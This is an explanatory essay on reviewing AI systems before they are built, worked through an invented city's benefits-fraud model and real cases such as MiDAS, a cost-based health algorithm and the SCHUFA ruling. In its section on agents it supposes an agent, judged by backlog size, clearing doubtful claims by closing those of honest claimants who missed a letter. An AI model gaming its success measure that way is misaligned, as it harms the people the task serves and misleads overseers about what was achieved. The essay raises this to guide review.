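# Ethics Review at Problem Framing: Deciding Who Bears the Consequences of an AI System's Failure Before Building It

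## What an ethics review at problem framing is

An ethics review at problem framing is an examination of a proposed AI system before anyone builds it. Problem framing, or problem formulation, is the stage at which an organisation turns a goal, such as catching fraud or hiring good staff, into a task for a machine. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, describe it as a point where a team has done little or no technical work and is still settling what the system is for. The reviewers have a proposal to read and no product to test. They ask three things about it:

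- Which decision will the system influence?
- Whom will it harm when it errs?
- Who will have the authority to review or reverse the result?

The second question is about affected persons. An affected person is anyone who is the subject of a decision or feels its effects, including people who never use the software or know it exists.

After the review, the organisation can build the system as proposed, build it under conditions, choose another design for the same goal, or not build it. The review is held this early because the last two options cost little while the system is a few pages of text, but become expensive once a contractor has delivered it.

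In an invented example, a city pays benefits to residents and suspects that some claims are fraudulent. Its benefits office proposes a model that would flag some claims for investigation, and payment would stop while an investigator looked into a flagged claim. The city would be the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. The developer, which builds the system, could be the city's own staff or a contractor. The reviewers could let the proposal go ahead or insist that payments continue during an investigation. They could also tell the office to design something else, such as a tool that spots incomplete forms so that a clerk can phone the claimant, or advise the city to build nothing and hire more investigators.

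### Errors, targets and proxies

A system that flags cases can flag one it should not (a false positive) or miss one it should flag (a false negative). In the invented city, a false positive stops an honest claimant's money, and a false negative leaves the city paying a fraudulent claim. If the developers set the model to flag more readily, it will usually miss less fraud but stop more honest claimants' money. Whoever chooses the setting therefore has to decide whether the claimants' losses or the city's matter more.

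Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a fraud detector called MiDAS for over two years before discovering that it had falsely flagged more than 90% of its cases (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024, *The Situate AI Guidebook*). By then the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

A model also needs a target variable, the measurable quantity that developers train it to predict. This is often not quite what the organisation cares about. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Nobody has a good measure of "personable", but the employer has sales figures, so the model ends up predicting applicants' sales. Sales are then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about.

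Some proxies do more damage than that one. For example, developers of policing tools often use arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrest records give a racially biased picture of who commits it. Passi and Barocas argue that a model's fairness often depends on what its designers chose to have it predict. The invented city's proposal is being reviewed now because the city has not yet made that choice.

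### Testing and pre-release review

Testing begins once a model exists. Engineers run the model on cases whose answers they already have and count the errors. This method assumes that the target variable is sound, and the arrest example shows how misleading that assumption can be. Developers who train a model on arrest records will probably test it on arrest records too, so a model that has learned the bias in the records will score well. Passi and Barocas point out that when the training and test data contain the same mistakes, there is no way to know when the model is wrong. In the invented city, a good test with independently checked cases could estimate how many flagged claimants are honest, but it would not settle whether a flag should stop anyone's payment.

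Pre-release review is broader than testing because reviewers examine a finished system before launch and can consider its users and safeguards as well as its scores. They have much better evidence than reviewers at the framing stage, because they can see what the system does, but they have fewer options left. Kawakami and colleagues observe that most responsible AI toolkits assume that someone has already decided to build the system. Improvements from these toolkits therefore tend to leave the underlying technology unchanged. The guidebook that Kawakami and colleagues designed with US public agencies and community advocates starts with the question of whether to build a system at all.

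A pre-build review takes place before an organisation commits to development. A later review is still needed, because nobody can measure a model's error rate before the model is built, but it comes too late to change the goal easily.

The playbook by Smith and colleagues covers the whole life of a system in six stages. In the first, problem formulation, the team asks whether the task needs AI and whether the model could harm people even if it succeeds. Appeals and recourse to a human come in the sixth, use and monitoring. The review described here considers these at the start because early software decisions affect them. In the invented city, how fast a wrongly flagged claimant gets paid again will depend partly on how the payment software handles a flag. The developers will decide this early, whether or not anyone has thought about appeals.

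### The gap that research ethics boards leave

Universities and hospitals already review research before it starts, but in the United States this review mostly does not catch harmful AI proposals.

An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are non-scientific and someone from outside the institution. The Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people who take part in research, gives the board the power to approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the board to weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public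 policy.

This limit is defensible, since a board that weighed a study's possible influence on policy could block research because its members disliked the policy, and IRBs already face complaints of overreach. But a federal advisory committee, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), noted in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that boards count benefits to everyone in their decisions but not risks to everyone. The committee expected most boards to read the clause as ruling out protection against group harms, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias.

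Many AI projects never reach the point where that clause applies. Elisa Hurley, who headed a professional association for research ethics, gave three reasons in PRIMR's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022). Companies own much of the data and often fall outside the regulations. Much of the remaining data is public or stripped of names, so research on it is largely exempt. The most serious risk falls on the people the finished tool is later used on, while the people in the training data face a fairly low risk. The Common Rule does not count those later people as research subjects.

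The gap is narrower in practice than the text suggests, at least for some bystanders. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) reports that IRBs regularly consider risks to people who are not subjects, despite having no clear mandate to do so. Many of its examples are physical risks to people close to the study, such as a subject's sexual partner in a vaccine trial. It also includes harm to communities from a study's findings, but concedes that research on data without identifiable individuals escapes review, even when the published conclusions could harm a group.

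The invented benefits model would probably never come before such a board. The city could argue that it is running an office, not doing research. SACHRP would reject part of that argument, because it holds that building a tool for use on data not yet collected resembles developing a diagnostic test and deserves the same oversight. But if a federal agency supported the project as a study of how to improve a benefits programme, the Common Rule would exempt it. The exemption includes studies of the procedures for obtaining benefits. The agency would have to list the project publicly before it began, but no board would have to review it.

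HHS may revise the Common Rule, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The examples it gives of possible changes include clearer terminology and wider exemptions for some low-risk research, but not a change to the long-range effects clause. Some institutions have worked around the problem. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford University's separate panel for risks to society.

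### From environmental to algorithmic impact assessment

People looked for harm before committing to a project long before they applied the practice to AI. Starting in 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Privacy regulators in several countries adapted the method in the 1990s, and a 2002 US law required federal agencies to assess privacy before developing or buying systems that handle personal information. In 2018, Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies.

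An impact assessment is a documented inquiry into a system's likely effects, which an organisation uses to set safeguards or decide whether to proceed. It overlaps with a review at problem framing but is not the same. Kawakami and colleagues note that organisations complete some AI impact assessments early and others after building or launching the system. They add that the assessments are not intended to get people to debate the underlying problem formulation together. A team can therefore complete an assessment thoroughly without asking whether the city needs a model.

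Environmental impact assessment is a discouraging precedent. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, it has rarely guided decisions about risk in advance, and has tended to turn to easier questions or become mere procedure. The article attributes much of this to a mismatch between benefits and harms. An innovation usually brings concrete, immediate benefits to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and unanticipated. The same is true in the invented city, where the benefits office can put its hoped-for savings in a budget, but no one has yet met the claimants whom the model will wrongly flag.

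### The case for acting early

The main argument for reviewing before development is that the team has spent little and can still change the goal, the target variable or the whole approach. Kawakami and colleagues report that teams commonly leave discussion of data and technical limits until later, when they have already invested in an idea and may be reluctant to explore others. Repairs at that point are unlikely to help much if the fault lies in the framing. Bernstein and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should reflect on ethics before decisions about data, models and evaluation become difficult to change.

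Kawakami and colleagues draw on a large body of case research that traces failed public-sector systems back to their earliest design decisions. This research is decent evidence that bad framing causes failures, but weaker evidence that a review would have caught them, because researchers can see which early choice mattered by working back from a known failure, which a reviewer reading the proposal can't do.

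An early review is also hard to time because the problem may change afterward. Passi and Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data science team and found that the problem was never fully fixed at the start. People kept renegotiating it, rarely with ethical considerations explicitly in mind. A panel could therefore approve one framing and the team could end up building another. Research ethics boards require investigators to report proposed changes and, except in an emergency, wait for approval before making them. Without a similar rule, a pre-build review covers only the initial framing.

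### Collingridge's dilemma

The main objection to early review is that nobody knows enough yet. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) gives the classic statement of this objection. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must be able to predict them and to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but cannot predict what it will do to society. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, users and public bodies have adapted to the technology and have reasons to keep it. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. A review at problem framing takes place at the early stage, when a system is easiest to change and its effects are hardest to predict.

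The dilemma is wrong as an absolute claim. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. In most of the major ones, the technology caused harm in a familiar way, even if the technology itself was new. A new factory process may be hard to understand, for example, but if it emits a known pollutant, regulators already know what that pollutant does. Control was harder where the technology caused harm in a new way, where the risk depended on how people and institutions responded, or where the technology was diffuse and loosely defined.

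Some harms from the invented benefits model are easy to foresee, and others are not. Any welfare office already understands the harm of stopping someone's income, so reviewers can see it without a forecast about AI. It is much harder to predict whether investigators will come to trust the flags too much, or whether honest people will stop applying, because those effects depend on behaviour. Researchers have run experiments on how well people can foresee such harms, but reviewers should expect to miss some. The article's successes also largely involve physical risks, so they are only a rough guide to software that makes decisions about people.

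Collingridge's own answer was to keep technologies corrigible, meaning that people can still correct them easily when the harm shows up, rather than to rely on better prediction. The question about reversal is therefore more important than its place at the end of the list suggests, because reviewers can answer it without foreseeing much. The invented city can find out before anyone writes code whether a member of staff will be able to restart a payment, even though it cannot know in advance how many honest claimants its model will flag.

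## Which decision the system influences and what it is asked to predict

A proposal for an AI system usually opens with a goal and moves quickly to a model. Reviewers need the whole chain of choices between the goal and the people affected, because a bad choice anywhere along it can hurt someone. In the invented city, the chain looks like this:

1. The goal is to pay out less money on fraudulent claims.
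2. The target variable could be whether an investigator recorded fraud on a past claim, though the city has not chosen one yet.
3. The score is the model's output for a single claim, such as a number between 0 and 1.
4. The threshold is the score above which the office treats a claim as flagged.
5. The action is what staff or software then do. Under the proposal, the payment system stops the money and an investigator receives the file.
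6. The consequence is what happens to the claimant, who may miss a rent payment while waiting.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed work on fairness in machine learning and found that most of it dealt with statistical modelling, and far less with problem formulation or what happens after launch.

Staffing may determine the threshold, even though it looks like a technical setting. Suppose the invented city receives 10,000 claims a month and its investigators can handle 200. The office would flag the 200 highest-scoring claims, and the threshold would be the score of the 200th. If the city doubled its investigators, the office would flag another 200 claimants a month, even though those claimants had done nothing different.

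A threshold set using data from one place can also be wrong for another. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that now use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. A city that bought a fraud model with a ready-made threshold would run the same risk.

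The action a flag triggers matters most to claimants. Two cities could use the same model and threshold, but one might have a clerk check flagged claims against payroll records while payments continue, and the other might stop the payments. The invented city has proposed stopping them, so its proposal covers both which claims to investigate and whose income to suspend. The office needs help only with choosing claims to investigate, because it has too few investigators to examine them all. It could use the model for that without suspending payments.

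Wang and colleagues trace much of this chain for eight systems. Four of them appear here:

| System | What the organisation wants to know | What the model predicts | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release the defendant, or how much bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being mistreated | Foster placement, or several referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate the family |
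| ImpactPro | A patient's medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to offer a programme for high-risk patients |
| Navigate | Whether a student will drop out | Varies, for example enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer the student help |

The second and third columns don't match exactly in any row. The Allegheny tool, for instance, predicts foster placements, which officials make, so it partly predicts what the child welfare system will do. It could score a family as high-risk because officials tend to place children from similar families in foster care.

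### Degrees of influence

A system can have more or less say over the action. Four degrees cover most cases, and the invented city could build any of them:

- The system informs. An investigator opens a claim for other reasons and sees the score next to the rest of the file.
- The system ranks. Investigators work through claims in the order of their scores.
- The system sets the default. A flag will stop the payment at the end of the day unless a member of staff steps in.
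- The system decides. A flag stops the payment at once, with no one looking at it first.

The proposal mixes two of these. The model only ranks cases for fraud, because an investigator reaches the finding, but it decides whether to suspend the claimant's payments in the meantime. The office could truthfully say that a human makes the final decision in every fraud case, and a reviewer who stopped there would miss the suspension.

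A label like "decision support" is also a poor guide to how staff will behave. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff who see that many alerts may stop responding to them. In other settings people follow the output almost without exception, as German banks did in the court case below.

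None of this can be observed before the system exists, but a reviewer can read the planned workflow and ask what happens to the claimant if no staff member acts. If payments stop, the software has at least set the default. It also helps to know how much time investigators will have for each claim and whether departing from the score will mean extra paperwork.

### Where the law draws the line

Governments and courts have had to settle how much a system must influence a decision before their rules apply. Canada's federal government set a low threshold in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.

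According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the system only supplies a score or a summary. It covers estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and the guide counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The directive does not cover clerical work, such as checking that a form has no empty fields, or the application of rules that leave no room for judgement, such as a minimum age set by regulation.

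The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to cities. If the invented benefits office were one of those institutions, it would have to comply whether a flag stopped a payment or only started a file check. It would have to complete an impact assessment, which is a scored questionnaire, before putting the system into production. A department can therefore build the system before assessing it, although it must consult its lawyers from the concept stage. The directive exempts laboratory experiments but covers even a small pilot if the results affect real clients.

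Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much harder to avoid this rule by having one company produce a score and another act on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

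A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. After the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to court, and the court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself a decision.

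The answer, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was yes. The judges checked three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that the term is broad enough to include calculating a score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the article names as a form of automated processing.
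- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The judges also considered what would follow if the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the only decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would have owed her an explanation but could not have given one, since a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

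Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful in the EU unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the scoring agency must now comply as well as the lender.

The ruling applies only where whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it, and the judges did not say how strongly, beyond accepting that "almost all cases" was enough. If the invented city were in the EU, Article 22 would very probably apply to a flag that stopped a payment with no human involved. A file check is harder to classify, because much would depend on how often investigators simply confirmed the model's output and whether a check alone significantly affects a claimant. The city might rely on the exception for systems authorised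 by law, since the GDPR's preamble includes fraud monitoring among the uses a law may permit. But such a law would have to let claimants obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

The Canadian test is easier to use in a review held before development. Any contribution to the decision counts, so reviewers can apply the test to a written proposal, whereas the European test depends partly on how staff behave after launch.

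### How a target changes without anyone deciding to change it

Both sets of rules concern what people do with a score, not what it measures. A project team may decide what the score measures bit by bit, as happened in one project that Passi and Barocas studied during six months of fieldwork. A company they call CarCorp collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager asked for data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

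The business team first had to define lead quality. Some thought it depended on salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

The data scientists needed records of past approvals to learn how dealers decided, but few dealers shared them. The data scientists advised the business team to collect more, and meanwhile both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had. The company held credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and the business analysts knew that lenders cared about those scores, so the credit score became the target variable.

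This caused a new difficulty because the scores came from several suppliers as overlapping ranges. The business analysts simplified the problem. Market research and some trade lore suggested that approval became much more likely above a score of 500, so the model now had to predict only whether a person's score was above or below 500.

It couldn't, because too many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, where the models did little better than chance. Free public data did not help, the team decided against buying more data, and the company halted the project two months later.

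No single person had changed the target. The business analysts supplied the definition of quality and the cut-off, the data scientists ruled out predicting dealers' decisions for lack of data, and everyone still described the goal as better leads. But the versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given most people a chance of reaching some dealer, but catered to the dealers' existing preferences, including any prejudices. The cut-off might have kept people below 500 from ever reaching a dealer, though it could also have led dealers to consider borrowers unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which version is fairer.

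The staff never debated replacing one column of data with another, and Passi and Barocas do not describe anyone objecting and losing the argument. The staff saw the change as a practical fix and had no particular occasion to ask whom it would shut out. Business needs, the available data and the price of more data shaped the project far more than anyone's ethical commitments did.

This is one project at one company, and it never launched. Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in several other projects there, but their study can't show how common such changes are. A loosely worded approval would miss these changes, because a panel that had approved "a model to improve lead quality" would have approved every version. In the invented city, "a model to detect fraud" would be just as loose, so the panel should approve a named target variable and action.

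Naming the prediction target is hard even for people trained in machine learning. Black and colleagues asked 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, to describe the prediction task in a field of their choice. In the group working on organ transplants, some wrote that the model decides who should receive an organ, and others that it predicts who would receive one. A developer can train a model on the second task because hospitals have records of who received organs, but those records don't show who should have received them.

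The same confusion arises in the invented city. If the developers train the model on which claims investigators opened in the past, it will predict whom investigators would suspect, including anyone they suspected unfairly. Confirmed fraud seems a better target, but the office can confirm fraud only on claims that someone investigated, so the records won't show whether the others were fraudulent. The developers could instead use overpayments, which are easier to measure, but many of those may be honest mistakes, some made by the office's own clerks.

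### When a proxy hides who needs help

A well-known example of a poorly chosen prediction target comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The developer of one such product trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Cost seems a reasonable proxy for need because sick people generally use more care.

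Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared patients' scores with their health. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software predicted cost well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, in part because Black patients had less access to care. The software therefore scored Black patients as needing less care.

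Black patients made up 17.7% of those who scored high enough to be identified for the programme automatically. When the researchers simulated a selection without the disparity, the share rose to 46.5%. They also worked with the developer on a different target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

As with arrest records, testing the software against its own target would not have revealed the problem. The remedy was to change what the software predicted. This is strong evidence that the choice of target can matter more than the quality of the model. The researchers needed health records and a working product to find the disparity, but a reviewer with only the proposal could have asked whether equally sick people always cost the same to treat. Anyone familiar with American healthcare would have known that they don't.

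### The case against predicting individuals' futures

In that case, predicting a better target fixed much of the problem. Wang and colleagues argue that a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization, has flaws that changing the target cannot remove. These systems use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. For example, a college might use machine learning to predict applicants' first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a fixed test score would not count, because it involves no machine learning.

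Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student whom a model correctly marks as likely to leave may be moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring is wasted. A decision can also change the outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.
- The target variable rarely matches what the organisation cares about, as with cost and illness.
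- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge. A lender, for example, knows about repayment only from people to whom someone gave a loan.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Error rates differ between groups. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score, one whose stated risks match actual frequencies in each group, cannot also give both groups the same rate of false positives.
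- Proper appeals are expensive and eat into the savings that justified the system.
- People adapt to the measure. Transplant officials rejected a plan to allocate kidneys by predicted years of survival partly because it would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young stood a better chance of a transplant.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these objections recur by reviewing 387 articles, reports and web pages. They found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences. For each of the 56 pairings of a system with an objection, they report concrete or partial evidence of the flaw. They conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, so a developer should have to show why a particular one is acceptable. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make the point less strongly, writing that these concerns cause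 predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

Many of the 56 pairings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to companies' secrecy. They also chose the eight systems for their severity and reach, so the sample can't show how a typical system performs. The shift in the burden of proof still seems justified, at least where an agency can take something away from people who have no alternative provider. Wang and colleagues ask for more justification when a system is public, leaves people little choice, has severe consequences or imposes a burden, and the invented benefits model meets all four conditions.

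It is less clear whether that model counts as predictive optimization. A claim is either already fraudulent or it isn't, so the model would not be predicting anyone's future in the ordinary sense, and the objection about the limits of prediction has less force. But the mismatch between target and goal, the unrepresentative records and the burden of appeals would still be problems. Wang and colleagues' main example of a system that people could not effectively contest is a Dutch fraud detection system that wrongly accused about 30,000 parents.

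### Replies to the argument

Defenders of prediction ask what agencies would do without it. Agencies would usually combine hand-written priority rules with staff discretion, an alternative that Liu and colleagues call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". The sociologists Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who coined the term, argue that such rules are crude, that the people who write them seldom test them, and that organised interest groups can get the rules to favour their own members. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but reply that officials could test rules if they wanted to, and that a well-designed formula simple enough to work out by hand often does about as well as machine learning.

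The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues offered a different defence, arguing that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no social policy problem of this kind. Stopping a claimant's money, for example, affects what the claimant does next.

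Results from deployed systems are mixed. Liu and colleagues report a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used data to decide which students to contact, and graduation rose by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested weak or no effects. Pretrial detention fell by 67% after New Jersey introduced risk scores for defendants, but other reforms were under way, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed. The Georgia State trial is the best evidence of the three. It shows that a programme built around data can help people, but not how much the prediction added, because it tested the advice and the data together. Liu's co-authors include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, and their later paper recommends evaluating predictions as part of an intervention instead of rejecting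 them outright.

Another way to test the argument is to ask what better prediction is worth. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, treats it as one policy lever among several, alongside helping more people or improving the help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply this to an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need, such as jobseekers who will be out of work for a long time. They use four quantities:

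- β is the share of the population that the agency wants to find.
- α is the share that it can afford to screen.
- R² is the fraction of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions explain.
- V is the fraction of the people in need whom the agency ends up screening.

They then define a prediction-access ratio:

PAR = (gain in V from screening more people) ÷ (gain in V from better predictions)

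The agency should pay for more screening if its cost divided by the cost of better predictions is less than the PAR.

Suppose the agency wants to find the neediest fifth of the population, can screen a fifth, and has predictions that explain a quarter of the variation. In the simplest version of the model, where outcomes and errors follow bell curves, it will find about 44% of the neediest fifth. If it screens two-fifths instead, it will find about 69% of them. If it keeps the same capacity and raises R² by 0.2, it will find about 54%. The PAR is about 2.4, so expanding screening is more cost-effective unless it costs over 2.4 times as much as improving the predictions.

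Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² lies between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can screen no more people than it wants to find. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. Better prediction helped most when existing predictions explained almost nothing or almost everything. This only partly supports the critics, because an agency choosing people blindly would gain a great deal from a crude model. Once it had that model, it would usually gain more from hiring staff than from refining the model.

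The calculation assumes that screening someone unnecessarily does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job counselling, but false for the invented city's proposal, where screening more claimants would mean stopping more honest people's money. If a flag only started a file check and payments continued, the assumption would be much closer to true. The city could then consider hiring more investigators without harming many more people.

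### Whether a simpler remedy would do

An agency pays for a model's staff time, data, maintenance and appeals with money it could spend on something else. In its *AI in Government Suitability Canvas* (2026), a worksheet for public agencies, the OECD asks teams to compare credible alternatives without AI before they commit to using it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for a similar stage, about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

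The *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use* (2025), from the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, goes further and says that using AI to accuse low-income people of fraud has failed repeatedly and is not a legitimate way to run a programme. The guide sets out no evidence for this, and the failures in Michigan and the Netherlands do not prove that every such system must fail. It also advises agencies to subtract the cost of oversight, complaints and appeals from their expected savings and see whether anything is left, which is harder to dispute.

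The invented city has at least two options besides hiring investigators and catching incomplete forms. It could compare every claim with payroll records and have a clerk phone the claimant about any difference. This is still automation, but it follows a rule that the claimant can understand and respond to. Or the city could investigate a random sample of claims. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for scarce goods such as college places. In fraud work, random selection would also let the city estimate how common fraud is, which it can't do from records of past suspicions. If fraud turned out to be rare, the city might no longer have a reason to build a model.

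When an agency is looking for something rare, most random checks find nothing. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) makes this point about eviction, where untargeted help goes mostly to people who would not have faced an eviction filing.

An agency can also target groups instead of individuals, for example by offering help to every household in a district. Ali Shirali and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises their result as showing that individual targeting does better only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) adds that very coarse estimates of how much each group would benefit can still give a near-optimal allocation. These results are about distributing help. They would be a poor guide to acting on suspicion, because stopping payments to a whole district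 would harm people who were included unnecessarily, while sending them clearer forms would not.

### General-purpose models

Unlike the developers discussed so far, the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, does not know which decisions the model will influence. The developer sells the same model to hospitals and benefits offices, and the customer chooses the decision later, perhaps in one typed sentence. If a clerk in the invented city pasted a claim into a chatbot and asked whether it looked fraudulent, the answer would influence a decision even though nobody had chosen a target variable or a threshold, or stated a definition of fraud to check the answer against.

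Under Canada's guide, whether the directive covers a system depends on how the system is used. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer is within scope, and so is a tool that summarises a client's information for an eligibility decision. Brainstorming and drafting documents are outside it. The same model can therefore move in and out of scope depending on what a member of staff asks it to do.

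AI developers use usage policies to make customers responsible for how they apply a model. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review outputs in high-risk fields such as law, healthcare and insurance, and required customers to disclose that they were using AI. These requirements applied to consumer-facing products, so a tool that only an agency's staff could see might have fallen outside them. Both companies revise their terms, so a review panel would need to read the version in force.

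Terms like these leave many framing questions unanswered. "Human review" could mean review before or after the action, and in the invented city an investigator would look at every flagged claim, but only after the money had stopped. A usage policy is also an agreement between the developer and its customer, and the claimant, who is not a party to it, may never learn that it exists. The deployer is the only organisation that knows both the decision and the people affected, so the ethics review has to happen there, for each use and not once for the model.

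### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching records, sending messages and updating files. It may never make anything that looks like a decision. Suppose the invented city replaced its proposed model with an agent that handles doubtful claims. The agent detects a discrepancy, writes to the claimant for a document, sets a deadline of ten days and marks the claim as incomplete. The payment software does not pay incomplete claims, so the claimant's money stops even though nobody has accused them of anything.

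Several of these steps look clerical, and the Canadian guide places checking a form for empty fields and sending an automatic email outside the directive. But under the guide, the directive also covers any system that makes one or more decisions in a series that contributes to the final decision. That would probably include an agent that chooses whom to write to and what to demand. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case supports the same conclusion, since the judges refused to treat a step as mere preparation when it largely determined the outcome. However, that case concerned a credit score, and a court might see a request for a document differently.

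A review of an agent therefore has to begin with a list of the actions it will be able to take. For the invented city, that list would include reading payroll records, writing to claimants, setting deadlines and changing the status of a claim. Reviewers can then trace how each action affects a claimant and identify which ones need a person's approval. They also have to check combinations of actions, because setting a deadline and changing a claim's status are each harmless until the payment software connects them.

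The target needs as much attention as the actions. An agent may have no target variable, only an instruction and some measure of success, and that measure can be as poor a proxy as healthcare costs were for illness. If the office told its agent to clear the backlog of doubtful claims and judged it by the size of the backlog, the agent could succeed by closing the claims of people who had missed a letter along with those of people who had lied.

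## Who is harmed when the system errs

Once reviewers know what a system will decide and what it will predict, they can work out who pays for its mistakes. This takes five steps:

1. List the affected people, including those who never deal with the system.
2. Separate false positives from false negatives, because they often harm different people.
3. Estimate how often each error will happen to each group, and how much it will cost them.
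4. Ask whether anyone could undo the harm afterwards.
5. Compare the result with the errors that staff make under the present practice.

In the invented city, a false positive harms the claimant first, and then anyone who relies on the claimant's income, such as children or a landlord. A false negative harms taxpayers, or other claimants if the city has a fixed benefits budget, while the person the model missed keeps the money. In other settings, both errors harm the person the system is judging. If a sepsis alarm misses a patient, they may go untreated, and if it flags a patient wrongly, they may receive drugs they don't need.

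For the third step, *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking how many people the system will affect directly, how often it will affect each of them, and how the answers differ by gender, race and socio-economic status. It also suggests asking what is the worst harm a person could conceivably suffer, however unlikely, from one contact with the system and from repeated contact.

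### A British case of stopped payments

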